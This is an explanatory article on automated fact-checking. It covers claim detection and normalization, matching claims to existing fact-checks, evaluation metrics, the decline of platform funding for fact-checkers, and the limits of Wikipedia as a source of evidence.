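# Automated fact-checking of online misinformation: what verification against Wikipedia can and cannot establish

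## Why people tried to automate fact-checking

Automated fact-checking uses software to assess whether a statement is true or, more modestly, whether a trusted body of text supports it. A typical system takes a statement, searches a collection of documents for passages on the same subject, and returns a label, often with the passages attached. In much of the research, the collection is a copy of Wikipedia from a particular date. Computer scientists who work on human language have built most of these systems. They adopted the task from journalism, where people had long done it by hand.

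The *claim* is the statement that someone submits to the system. The *corpus* is the text the system can search, and the *evidence* is the passages it bases its answer on. That answer is the *verdict*, usually Supported, Refuted or Not Enough Information. Not Enough Information means only that the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim, so the claim may still be true.

Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because many systems never assess the evidence itself. Most approaches assume their source is trustworthy, count whatever they can retrieve from it as evidence, and treat veracity as agreement with that evidence. By this definition, a system that repeats an error in Wikipedia is still correct. Thorne and Vlachos (2018), in an earlier survey, *Automated Fact Checking*, write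 that checking a claim against Wikipedia is not a complete fact-check "unless we restrict world knowledge to Wikipedia".

*Misinformation* is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of those who spread it, and *disinformation* is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. Comparing a sentence with an encyclopedia does not show why someone wrote it. As Thorne and Vlachos point out, fact-checking can help to find misinformation but cannot identify which of it is disinformation.

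Human fact-checking is also a different job from content moderation. A fact-checker investigates a claim and publishes the finding. Members of the International Fact-Checking Network, the profession's main standards body, must disclose their methods and funding and document each check so that others can replicate it. A moderator decides whether a platform should leave a post alone, label it, show it to fewer people or remove it. The jobs are easy to confuse because platforms have paid fact-checkers and set terms for their work. For example, Meta bars its fact-checking partners from checking political speech, as Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez (2026) note in *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society*. Yet fact-checking developed around holding politicians to account.

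### One claim from post to publication

Suppose a post says, "The Eiffel Tower is hideous, and it only opened in 1899." The system first drops the opinion and keeps the date as the claim to check. It then searches its copy of Wikipedia and retrieves a sentence from the article on the tower, which gives the opening year as 1889. A model known as the judge compares the claim with that sentence and returns Refuted. To explain the verdict, the system shows the sentence and points out that the years conflict. A fact-checker then checks whether this is the right tower, whether the system restated the post fairly, and whether there is a better source than an encyclopedia. If the result holds up, the fact-checker publishes it. The platform decides separately whether to label the post.

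Guo and colleagues' framework consists of claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification, which includes both the verdict and its justification. The framework does not cover review or publication.

### The motive of scale

Checking claims by hand is slow. Thorne and Vlachos report that one claim can take from under an hour to a few days, depending on its complexity, and Guo and colleagues report several hours or days. Both surveys rely on the same work from 2015, so the figures predate the AI tools that fact-checkers now use. Still, anyone can publish a post, and it can reach hundreds of millions of people while a journalist is still looking for the statistics to check it.

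Many fact-checkers tag their articles with ClaimReview, a code that lets search engines recognise a fact-check. The *2025 census* (2025) by the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research group at Duke University, counted about 38,000 tagged articles in the first five months of 2025, down from about 40,500 in the same months of 2024. The 2025 figure is roughly 250 a day worldwide. The real number is higher because some organisations do not use the tag, but it would have to be orders of magnitude higher to keep pace with even one large platform.

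People in journalism as well as computer science called for tools to take over parts of fact-checking. In 2014 Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel proposed treating it as a chain of language-processing tasks: identifying claims, finding evidence and producing verdicts. Their dataset of 221 statements was too small to train a model on, and larger ones followed. Thorne and Vlachos described the goal as reducing "the human burden" of assessing claims, which leaves open whether a human stays in the process.

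An example in Guo and colleagues' survey shows what takes up fact-checkers' time. In a presidential debate in September 2020, Donald Trump said of manufacturing, "I brought back 700,000 jobs", and added that Barack Obama and Joe Biden had brought back nothing. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rated this False. Manufacturing jobs rose by about 450,000 under Trump before the pandemic, and by 916,000 under Obama and Biden, counting from the recovery from the Great Recession. PolitiFact argued that this was the fairest comparison if Trump's losses during the pandemic were also left out. Software can fetch employment figures quickly, but faster retrieval does little to shorten the work of choosing a starting date and defending that choice.

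### The retreat of platform money

Fact-checking grew quickly in the mid-2010s because social media companies, Meta above all, began to pay for it. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, where it has since relied on Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts. The International Fact-Checking Network, in its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025), expected Meta to phase out the programme globally by 2026.

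Meta's professional fact-checking programme was still running outside the United States in 2026, though its future is in doubt. On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. The company hopes that notes will end the need for professional fact-checking there but has set no date, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). During the test Meta is keeping the existing programme and not showing the notes to the public, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*. A regional network of 47 fact-checking organisations has asked Meta not to replace fact-checking with notes, as has Meta's Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that the company funds to review its moderation decisions.

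Fact-checkers' finances have already suffered. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) draws on a February 2026 survey answered by 141 organisations in 71 countries. Meta's programme supplied an average of 34.3% of their revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% the year before, and TikTok's share fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. Among the respondents, 38.3% had cut full-time staff and 76% described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis. The survey probably understates the losses because it reached only organisations that were still open.

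Fewer projects have closed so far than those numbers might lead one to expect. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), the Duke group's latest count, lists 437 active projects on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened during 2025 and more than 30 stopped, including Logically Facts, an Irish-based outlet that had lost its revenue from both Meta and TikTok. The total is still more than double that of 2016.

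Having fewer professional fact-checkers leaves more claims unchecked, which strengthens the case for automation, but it also removes part of the evidence that some automated systems need. There is some sign of a gap in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, where Mantzarlis (2026) found notes on just 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked, although that website's selection is not a sample of everything false on Instagram. Some automated systems work by matching a new claim to an old fact-check, so they can handle only claims that resemble something a person has already investigated. The Oversight Board made a similar point about Community Notes, which often rely on fact-checkers' work.

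Fact-checkers mostly want help from AI. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 of them for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026). Many already used AI to transcribe, summarise, gather evidence and find earlier checks, and one described it as "part of the solution to deal with misinformation at scale". Many also wanted a person to approve anything AI drafts for publication. Their income is at stake, so they have an interest in saying this, but they also know better than most people where the tools fail.

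### How researchers score a system

People usually use scores to describe what automated fact-checking can do, and the common scores take a little arithmetic to understand. For example, a system might check 100 claims, of which 20 should be labeled Refuted and 80 Supported. It labels 25 claims Refuted and gets 15 of those right.

*Precision* is the share of the system's Refuted labels that are correct: 15 out of 25, or 0.60. *Recall* is the share of the claims deserving Refuted that the system found: 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Low precision means false alarms, and low recall means misses. *F1* combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

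F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The same calculations for Supported give a precision of 70/75, a recall of 70/80 and an F1 of about 0.90. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, here about 0.78, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

Accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If 80 of 100 claims are Supported and 20 are Refuted, a system that always answers Supported is right on 80 of them. Its F1 is 0.89 for Supported and zero for Refuted, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.44. None of these scores measures whether the reference labels were right or whether readers were better informed.

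### What researchers said the systems were for

Scale explains why people wanted automation, but not what the software should do or who should use it. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, looked for answers in 100 highly cited papers, nearly all from 2014 to 2021. They recorded what each model does, how someone would apply it, who would act on its output and to what end, using the papers' introductions and, where necessary, their abstracts. Two of the three did the coding. Their agreement on the intended uses was 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is respectable for this kind of judgement.

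Eighty-two of the papers aimed to limit misinformation, but 56% of papers described the intended use vaguely. About 31% proposed to identify possible misinformation without explaining what would happen to it next, 19% opposed misinformation in general without giving an application, and 14% promised to debunk claims but left it unclear whether the system would replace or assist fact-checkers. (The figures overlap because one paper could describe several uses.) Among the clear aims, full automation of fact-checking was the most common at 22%, ahead of assisting fact-checkers at 18%. No paper named human moderators as the people who would act on the output, although moderators handle the posts.

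One example of vague opposition is the paper that introduced FEVER, the best-known benchmark for checking claims against Wikipedia. Vlachos co-wrote that paper, so he is partly criticizing his own work.

The methods were also poorly suited to the stated aims. Of the papers that aimed to replace professional fact-checkers entirely, 81% relied on classification, in which a model assigns a label or score to a claim. Only 31% included any retrieval of evidence, though most of a good fact-check consists of finding evidence and explaining it, and the label is a small part. A classifier that sees only the wording of a claim and some facts about the speaker may learn which phrasings tend to accompany falsehoods. But it cannot look up how many manufacturing jobs there were in 2019, so a false claim worded like a true one will pass. Systems meant to assist fact-checkers had a milder version of this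 problem. Several papers proposed giving fact-checkers truth scores, although fact-checkers had already told other researchers that they doubted the scores were of much use.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues criticize automatic removal most strongly, in which software deletes whatever it classifies as false. They argue that removal can push the same message onto other platforms or draw attention to it, because people go looking for what someone has tried to hide. A biased classifier, or an owner with an agenda, could also remove true statements. They conclude that removal would probably fail, either by leaving belief in the falsehood intact or by reducing belief in things that are true. This is a plausible inference, but the studies they cite concern cases such as Twitter's flags on Trump's posts and the migration of two Reddit communities to other sites, and none of them tests an automated fact-checker.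 The criticism also applies to few of the 100 papers, since four envisaged automated moderation and about half of those proposed outright removal.

Introductions may not fully reveal why researchers built a tool, since authors write them to persuade. Schlichtkrull and colleagues acknowledge that people often find uses for a tool that its makers never thought of, and a benchmark can be valuable without naming who will use it. But they counted pure scientific curiosity, which 8% of the papers stated, as a clear aim, so authors who simply wrote that they wanted to know whether the task was possible would not have been called vague. Schlichtkrull and colleagues criticized papers that promised to fight misinformation without explaining how. Only 18% of the clear accounts of use, and none of the vague ones, cited research to show that the proposed use would work.

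For *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?* (Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), the same three researchers worked with Eric Chamoun to build a tool that uses a Google language model to do the coding automatically. They ran it on 102 papers from 2023 and 2024.

| Share of papers | Earlier sample, coded by hand | 2023–2024, coded by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Aim at full automation | 22.0% | 7.8% |
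| Aim to assist fact-checkers | 18.0% | 27.5% |
| Would have the model replace human fact-checkers | 24.0% | 3.9% |
| Would have it identify claims | 36.0% | 55.9% |
| Generate justifications | 9.0% | 21.6% |

Chamoun and colleagues interpret recent research as a shift from trying to replace fact-checkers to trying to help them, and attribute it to a growing awareness of what language models cannot do. They also report more papers driven by scientific curiosity, many of which test language models, and more papers with vague aims, particularly those that present debunking as a goal without specifying the human's role.

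The two columns were produced by different methods, and the newer one is rough. When the team tested the tool on hand-coded papers, its precision in spotting vague aims was 76% and its F1 was 59%. Those figures imply a recall of about 48%, so it missed around half of the vague papers. Because the tool undercounts vagueness overall, false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the reported rise. The rise in vague debunking is less certain, because the tool sometimes defaults to that category when the classification is uncertain. Its F1 for full automation was only about 50%, so the 7.8% figure could be fairly inaccurate.

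The direction of the shift is more credible than its size, partly because fact-checkers' expectations have moved the same way. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, the share who expected AI to lead their work over the next three years fell from 12.9% to 5.8%, while 73% expected it to play a supporting role. By then, more than half of the organisations had made AI tools part of their daily work.

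## Finding and restating the claims to check

Before a fact-checking system can check a post, a person or a program has to turn it into a claim. That was easy with the Eiffel Tower post, which held one opinion and one date. Other posts refer to "her" without a name, give a day without a year, depend on a photo, or imply something without stating it. Turning these posts into claims means leaving things out, and the judge later reads only the claims.

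### Checkable claims and claims worth checking

A claim is checkable if evidence could show it to be right or wrong, so "This government is a disgrace" is not checkable. "I had eggs for breakfast" is checkable but too trivial for a fact-checker to investigate. Researchers therefore separate detecting checkable claims from judging their *check-worthiness*, or how much priority they deserve. Check-worthiness usually means perceived public importance or interest, according to *ContextClaim* (2026), though some researchers look for claims that could cause harm.

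ClaimBuster, the first system for detecting check-worthiness, was trained on sentences that people had sorted into non-factual statements, unimportant factual claims and factual claims worth checking. Training a system on what fact-checkers chose to check would risk treating important claims as unimportant, because fact-checkers lack the time for many important claims, as Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021) point out in *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*. Popularity is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what needs checking, since breaking news is often both popular and accurate. Most systems rank claims by score, so that fact-checkers can start at the top and stop when they run out of time.

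CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking software at the European conference CLEF, had no task in 2026 for check-worthiness detection, which means picking out the claims worth checking. Its organisers, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), still write in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* that experts have repeatedly stressed how much this step matters to them. Amatya, V and Setty (2026) report recent scores in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*. They tested models on 2,740 sentences from the 2016 US presidential debates, of which 725 were check-worthy, and on 317 English sentences from the 2024 CheckThat! competition, of which 107 were. Two of the three researchers work at Factiverse, a startup that sells fact-checking software and wants a model cheap enough to run on every incoming sentence.

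| Model | Debates: F1 for check-worthy | Debates: weighted F1 | CheckThat! 2024: F1 for check-worthy | CheckThat! 2024: weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.685 | 0.843 | 0.731 | 0.835 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.631 | 0.832 | 0.761 | 0.855 |
| Factiverse's own trained model | 0.505 | 0.789 | 0.547 | 0.754 |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | 0.517 | 0.568 | 0.655 | 0.688 |

Weighted F1 counts each label in proportion to how common it is, so the many sentences that aren't worth checking raise the score. The F1 for check-worthy sentences is more informative, because those are the ones a fact-checker needs. Gemma's main fault was selecting too many sentences. It picked out 65.7% of the debate sentences, while people had picked out 26.5%.

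Amatya and colleagues correct for this kind of bias without retraining the model. For each new sentence, their software finds the most similar sentences that people have already labeled, with 1 for check-worthy and 0 for not. It works out how far the model's scores were off on those neighbours, and adds the average error to the new score:

corrected score = model's score + average of (human label − model's score) over the neighbours

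If the model scores a sentence 0.3 and scored its neighbours too low by 0.4 on average, the sentence's score rises to 0.7 and passes the threshold of 0.5. With ten neighbours, Gemma's weighted F1 on the debates rose from 0.568 to 0.760. But the method still depends on wording. It lowered the score of "I have no loans from Russia" from 0.30 to −0.33, although the people who labeled the debates thought the sentence worth checking. Such a sentence matters because a presidential candidate said it, and similar sentences from other people may not matter.

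### Rewriting a post as a claim

Once a system has found a statement to check, it has to restate it. Researchers use the term *claim normalization* for turning a messy post into a short sentence that states its central claim. This resembles summarising, but a summary can leave out a crucial fact or add something that wasn't in the original. *Reasoning-Guided Claim Normalization for Noisy Multilingual Social Media Posts* (2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring that a reader be able to verify the new sentence without having seen the post.

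In an invented example, someone posts a reply in April 2026 in a thread about Helen Ward, the mayor of a small town. The reply includes a photo of a motor yacht and reads, "She signed the bridge contract on 12 March, and a week later her brother bought this boat. Funny how that works."

| Step | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting checkable statements | The contract and the boat | "Funny how that works", the clearest sign of an accusation |
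| Ranking by check-worthiness | Both statements, with a score | Possibly the whole post, if local matters rank low |
| Rewriting | "Mayor Helen Ward signed the bridge contract on 12 March 2026, and her brother bought a boat a week later" | The photo, and the assertion that this is the boat he bought |
| Splitting | One claim about the signature and one about the purchase | The suggested link between them |

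The rewriting step needs more than the post, since the mayor's name comes from the thread and the year from the date of posting. Without the thread, a system can guess who "she" is or give up. The instructions one team gave its model, reproduced in *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), tell it to discard any sentence with an ambiguity it cannot resolve, even if parts of the sentence are clear and checkable. That loses claims, but a wrong guess could be worse, because the judge might then return a confident verdict about the wrong woman.

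The same instructions warn the model that it has only the text of a post, which may have appeared beside a photo or video. For example, the claim in a sample entry on the CheckThat! Lab's *Task 2* page for 2026 describes a photo supposedly from a hacked account. A language model judged the claim 15 times from text alone, answering False nine times and Conflicting six times. Its explanations mostly repeat that the evidence does not mention any such photo, but that does not show the claim is false.

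The insinuation in the Ward post is harder to recover than the photo. Both claims could be Supported while the post still misleads, since its point is that someone bribed the mayor. A system could add a third claim, "The contractor paid for the boat", and a good fact-checker would look into it. But the person who wrote the post never said so and could deny meaning it. An encyclopedia is also unlikely to record who paid for the boat.

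### Splitting claims, and claims with numbers

Splitting a claim makes sense when one half is true and the other false, because a single verdict would hide the difference. It also gives the search engine simpler queries. But the pieces can be too simple. V, Setty and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims*, give the example of a claim that discretionary spending rose by "20-some percent" in two years without the stimulus and by over 80 percent with it. The first question in their breakdown is whether discretionary spending has increased in the past two years, and the answer would be "yes" whether it rose by 2% or 20%.

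That example is from QuanTemp, a collection of more than 15,000 claims about quantities or dates that 45 fact-checking organisations have checked. Almost half involve statistics, such as an unemployment rate, about a quarter concern when something happened, and the rest involve ranges or comparisons. Numbers can make a claim seem more credible whether or not they are right, and they are easy to take out of context. One claim, that the US Centers for Disease Control had "quietly" deleted 6,000 vaccine deaths from its website, exaggerated a clerical correction.

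In the 2025 competition, ten teams classified 3,656 English claims as True, False or Conflicting, using evidence from a web search. The organisers had excluded fact-checking websites from the search to keep published verdicts out of the evidence. The best team reached a macro-F1 of 59.54% and was the only one to beat the organisers' earlier baseline, though not by a statistically significant margin. The last team scored 25.57%, the score a system would get by answering False every time. V and colleagues concluded that the task was "far from being solved".

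The best Arabic score was much higher, at 96.15%, but the Arabic data had no claims labeled Conflicting. That label covers partly right claims, which cause much of the difficulty in English and Spanish.

For 2026 the organisers changed the task. Each training claim came with 20 attempts by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to reason its way to a verdict. Teams had to build software that ranks such attempts and takes a final verdict from the best of them. One team, Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, reported a macro-F1 of 58.98% on the English test. Their F1 was 88.77% for False, 72.42% for True and only 12.74% for Conflicting. (Those three figures average 57.98%, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint, but Conflicting is far behind in any case.)

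The similarity to the previous year's best score does not show that progress has stopped, since the setup was different and the organisers had planned new test sets. These results are also weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, because Sinha and Shrestha used a model with seven billion parameters to choose among the answers of another small model.

They also tried splitting each claim into at most two parts, which lowered their macro-F1 to 55.79%. They concluded that splitting adds noise. The problem may be narrower, because each part inherited the verdict on the whole claim during training. If a False claim consists of a true half and a false half, the software learns to label the true half False as well. The F1 for True fell by almost eight points while the F1 scores for the other two verdicts rose slightly, which fits this explanation, though Sinha and Shrestha did not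 test it.

### Matching a claim to an existing fact-check

Before searching for evidence, a system can find out whether a person has already fact-checked the claim. This is called *claim matching*, and it suits rumours because people often repeat them. By the time of Nakov and colleagues' survey, Donald Trump had repeated one false claim more than 80 times. Speed also matters, because for some viral claims, over half the spread happens within ten minutes.

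Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues (2025) describe a typical design in *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims*. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares the list for a new post with the lists for the fact-checked claims in a database and ranks the claims by similarity. This can match a rumour to its paraphrase even if they share few words.

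The usual measure is success@10, the share of posts for which a correct fact-check appears among the top ten results. Vykopal and colleagues used a collection of 206,000 fact-checks and 28,000 posts. When post and fact-check were in the same language, their best embedding model averaged 84% across 20 languages, compared with 62% for a standard method based on shared words. In a 2025 competition on the same problem, the system in *fact check AI at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) placed tenth in the multilingual part with 92%, and fifth with 80% when it had to match across languages. A word-based system, in *Duluth at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), scored 69% and came 23rd of 28.

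These results show that the software is good at finding a fact-check that exists, but researchers build the tests from posts with known matches, so the tests don't measure whether it can detect that a claim has no fact-check. A ranking always has a top ten, even for a claim that nobody has checked. Vykopal and colleagues therefore had language models read the 50 closest results and discard the irrelevant ones. The best model, Mistral Large, removed 90% of the irrelevant fact-checks but also 15% of the relevant ones.

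They then asked the models for a verdict on 1,000 posts, of which 880 were false, 65 unverifiable and 55 true. Given only the post, Mistral Large had a macro-F1 of 27%, lower than the 31% it would have scored by always answering False. When it was also given the matching fact-checks and their ratings, it reached 63%. Nearly all of its usefulness came from the work of people who had already investigated the claim. Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge that the system may struggle where no relevant fact-check exists.

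Even a claim that closely matches one already checked may need a different verdict. A claim about infection rates can be false this week and true the next. A new version of an old rumour may change the one detail that matters, such as the number of deaths, and the old verdict then does not apply. For a new claim, someone has to find new evidence. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, tested a system that searches the web on 174 claims less than a day old, and had to hire seven professional fact-checkers to produce verdicts for comparison.

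### What fact-checkers choose to check

Fact-checkers differ a good deal in what they choose to investigate. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, compared 10,710 articles from PolitiFact with 11,639 from Snopes, another American fact-checker, published between January 2016 and August 2022. Software found matching PolitiFact claims for 749 of the Snopes articles, or about 6.5%. The ratings differed in 228 of these cases, but the researchers found just one real contradiction when they read them. The other differences had causes such as different rating scales, different emphasis or slightly different claims. One supposed match paired a claim that five people had died in the Capitol riot with a claim that only one had.

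The two organisations seldom checked the same claim, but when they did, they almost always agreed. Arya and colleagues interpret the small overlap as poor coordination that leaves gaps in coverage. It could equally be a sensible division of labour, since two organisations cover more claims if they avoid repeating each other's work. The 6.5% figure is not enough to tell which is right, because it does not count the claims that both organisations missed. Because the overlap is small, a matching system should draw on as many organisations as possible.

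The organisations are more alike in what they leave out. They mostly pick claims they suspect are false, and only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's rated a claim True or Mostly True. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found that 8% of a larger collection of about 116,000 verdicts, from 39 organisations, rated the claim true. Among organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share of true verdicts was 1.1%. Across the whole collection, that share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024.

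Selecting claims this way is a reasonable use of a journalist's time, but it distorts tests of software. Suppose a system catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. In a test set with 90 false claims and 10 true ones, it flags 81 false claims and one true one, a precision of 99%. On a stream of posts with 10 false claims and 90 true ones, the same system flags nine of each, and its precision is 50%. A score on claims that fact-checkers selected can therefore greatly overstate how well the system would do on everything people post.

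Wack and Warren's October 2026 study gives some idea of what readers want checked. On X, people can reply to a post and ask Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether the post is true. The researchers took a 10% random sample of such requests from January and February 2026, identified by phrases like "is this true". After removing deleted posts and replies within conversations, they had 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts. They used a Claude model to classify Grok's answers and compared the posts with the public record of Community Notes.

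Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. With mixed answers and refusals included, it judged 40.0% true and 37.9% false. Wack and Warren conclude that when readers doubt a post, it is about as likely to be accurate as inaccurate.

Community Notes did little for either group. Only 3.3% of the posts displayed a note, and 89.6% of the posts that Grok judged true had received no note, displayed or not. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes saying that a post was accurate, but X's rules do not allow such notes to appear under posts. A reader who doubts a true post can get an answer from Grok, typically within a minute, but not from a Community Note.

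The 51.4% figure is based on Grok's verdicts, which are sometimes wrong. Wack and Warren gave a sample of the posts to a second AI system, Perplexity. Where it could reach a judgement, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This supports the rough balance, though two systems that search the same web can make the same mistake. Also, people who tag Grok don't always doubt the post. The Claude model classed about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, but excluding those only moved the figure to 53.2%. The study covers one assistant on one platform over two months, and people who tag a chatbot in public may not resemble other readers.

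Still, there is evidence that true verdicts are scarce because of how fact-checkers choose claims. Wisconsin Watch, one of the 39 organisations, answers readers' questions with a plain yes or no, and 73.7% of its verdicts were true.

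## Wikipedia as a source of evidence

When nobody has checked a claim before, a fact-checking system has to find its own evidence, and many designers have chosen Wikipedia as the place to search. It is free to copy and covers an enormous range of subjects. Its sentences tend to be short statements of fact, which are easy to compare with a claim, and the links between articles let software follow a subject from one page to the next. Anyone can also download the whole encyclopedia as it was on a given day, which researchers need because they can compare two systems fairly only if both search the same text. FEVER, for instance, uses a 2017 copy with 5.4 million pages.

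Wikipedia is also fairly reliable. Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Citation Needed*, cite several studies which found that its articles are generally of high quality and that editors quickly correct most vandalism. Three of the four people who wrote the paper worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia.

### Verifiable, but not necessarily true

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires everything in an article to come from a reliable published source. Editors cannot add something they are certain is true until such a source has published it. The policy used to describe the threshold for inclusion as "verifiability, not truth". The Wikipedia essay *Verifiable but not false* denies that this meant indifference to truth. According to another essay, *Verifiability, and truth*, publication was only ever a minimum requirement, though false information has sometimes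 appeared on Wikipedia because a reliable source had published it.

A Supported verdict therefore means that a claim agrees with a volunteer's summary of what somebody else published. Under the policy, editors may not cite one Wikipedia article as a source for another, because anyone can edit it. They must instead confirm what the article's cited source says, a step that a fact-checking system skips if it reads only the article.

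Editors also may not combine sources to reach a new conclusion, which fact-checkers routinely do. PolitiFact's comparison of manufacturing jobs under Trump and Obama depended on its own choice of starting dates. An editor could add that comparison to an article only after PolitiFact or someone else had published it, so Wikipedia is unlikely to contain the analysis that a new political claim needs. Where reliable sources disagree, editors should present each side under the policy. An article may therefore contain one sentence that supports a claim and another that refutes it, and the verdict can depend on which one the system retrieves.

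Many sentences on Wikipedia have no source. Redi and colleagues write that almost all articles contain some unverified claims. In February 2019, more than 350,000 English articles had a "citation needed" tag, which editors use to ask for a source. By September 2025, the number was over 550,000, according to *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026). The increase does not prove that sourcing got worse, since Wikipedia also grew and editors may have become more willing to add tags.

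### Events and subjects that are missing

A 2017 copy of Wikipedia cannot cover what happened in 2018, and it will keep supporting claims that someone holds an office after that person has left. Trokhymovych and Saez-Trumper (2021), in *WikiCheck*, ran into this problem when they used claims from FEVER to test a tool that searches the live site. In May 2021, 11.51% of the articles their tool found had no matching text in FEVER's 2017 copy. They had also dropped about 4.3% of the claims because in 2020 they could no longer reach the articles that FEVER gives as evidence. Searching the live site therefore adds new evidence but loses some of the old. These figures understate the change, since an article present on both dates may have been rewritten.

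Many subjects have no Wikipedia article. To estimate how many, Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, write an encyclopedia from memory. The model began with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, wrote one on each suitable subject that the article linked to, and repeated the process with the new articles until there were about a million. English Wikipedia had articles on 567 of 1,000 subjects drawn at random from this encyclopedia. It covered all ten of the sampled subjects one link away from Bush but only 51% of those six links away.

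Saeed and Razniewski then took up to ten claims from each of the 567 generated articles and had another model compare them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. On average, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and did not settle 30.5%. The 1.2% may be too high, because a person who reviewed 99 of the model's verdicts, 33 of each kind, considered only 24 of the claims refuted.

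The subjects a language model chooses are an unusual sample. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) warn in *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper, that the model may have invented some of them, and an encyclopedia should not cover invented subjects. But vetted websites had usable evidence on 311 of the 433 subjects missing from Wikipedia, which suggests that most of those 433 are real. Wikipedia probably covers the subjects of viral posts better, because such posts often involve famous people.

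A Wikipedia article on the right subject can still lack the fact needed to check a claim. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) took claims from AI-written biographies of people who have Wikipedia articles and checked each one against a web search and against the person's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. The article supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly all of the claims that the article did. The method somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the missing facts could have been in other Wikipedia articles. Still, when a system that searches only Wikipedia returns Not Enough Information, the usual reason may be that the fact is missing from Wikipedia.

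### Other places and other languages

English Wikipedia covers some parts of the world better than others. Saeed and Razniewski had DeepSeek-V3 write about subjects connected with the US civil rights movement and with Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. Wikipedia had articles on 83.0% of the civil rights subjects and 70.3% of the colonisation subjects. It could not settle 17.4% of the claims about civil rights and 24.8% of those about colonisation.

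Searching another language edition may help, but each edition has its own articles and citation rules, so the same claim can receive different verdicts in two languages. Smaller editions get less help from software. Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues write in *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (2026) that research on finding sentences that need citations has largely overlooked languages with few digital resources. They assembled examples in 18 languages and found that small models trained for the task did much better than large language models given only instructions. Small models trained only on English examples also beat the large ones in other languages. Such models could help volunteers find unsourced sentences in a small edition, but they would not fill the gaps where articles are missing.

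### Citations that do not support the sentence

Wikipedia's policy requires a source to support the sentence that cites it. The Wikimedia Foundation is exploring whether software can check this, and a researcher there began by checking some citations by hand. The sample came from 300 edits to English Wikipedia in December 2025 that appeared to add a citation. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, the public log of the project, gives results for the first 51 claims:

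| What the researcher found | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| The source fully supports the claim | 30% |
| It supports part of the claim | 25% |
| It does not support the claim | 25% |
| It is not in English | 10% |
| It is behind a paywall, broken or otherwise unavailable | 10% |

All 51 claims behind these numbers came from people who had made fewer than ten edits. A volunteer who had built a similar tool found a much lower rate of unsupported claims in a different sample, and the researcher agreed that this rate was probably closer to that of Wikipedia as a whole. Other editors may also have removed some of the bad additions since.

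Partial support is common because one sentence often contains several facts. For example, one sentence in the sample says that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it signed to A&M Records in 1989. The researcher counted four components in it, including the year and A&M's status as a major label. The first fifty claims averaged 4.5 components. An experienced editor might accept a source that confirms the signing and rely on other sources for the rest. Software that checks each component separately could report that the source does not support most of the sentence. Most of the partly supported claims seemed likely to be true, although the cited sources did not fully confirm them.

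Software cannot give an answer for almost half of new citations. About 10% have no web address or no clear claim attached, often because the source is a book. About 25% of websites block automated access, and roughly another 10% return a page without the relevant text. In a small trial on 37 claims whose sources it could read, gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, recognised unsupported claims well but was too strict about supported ones. It made two of its mistakes because the text it received left out the publication date.

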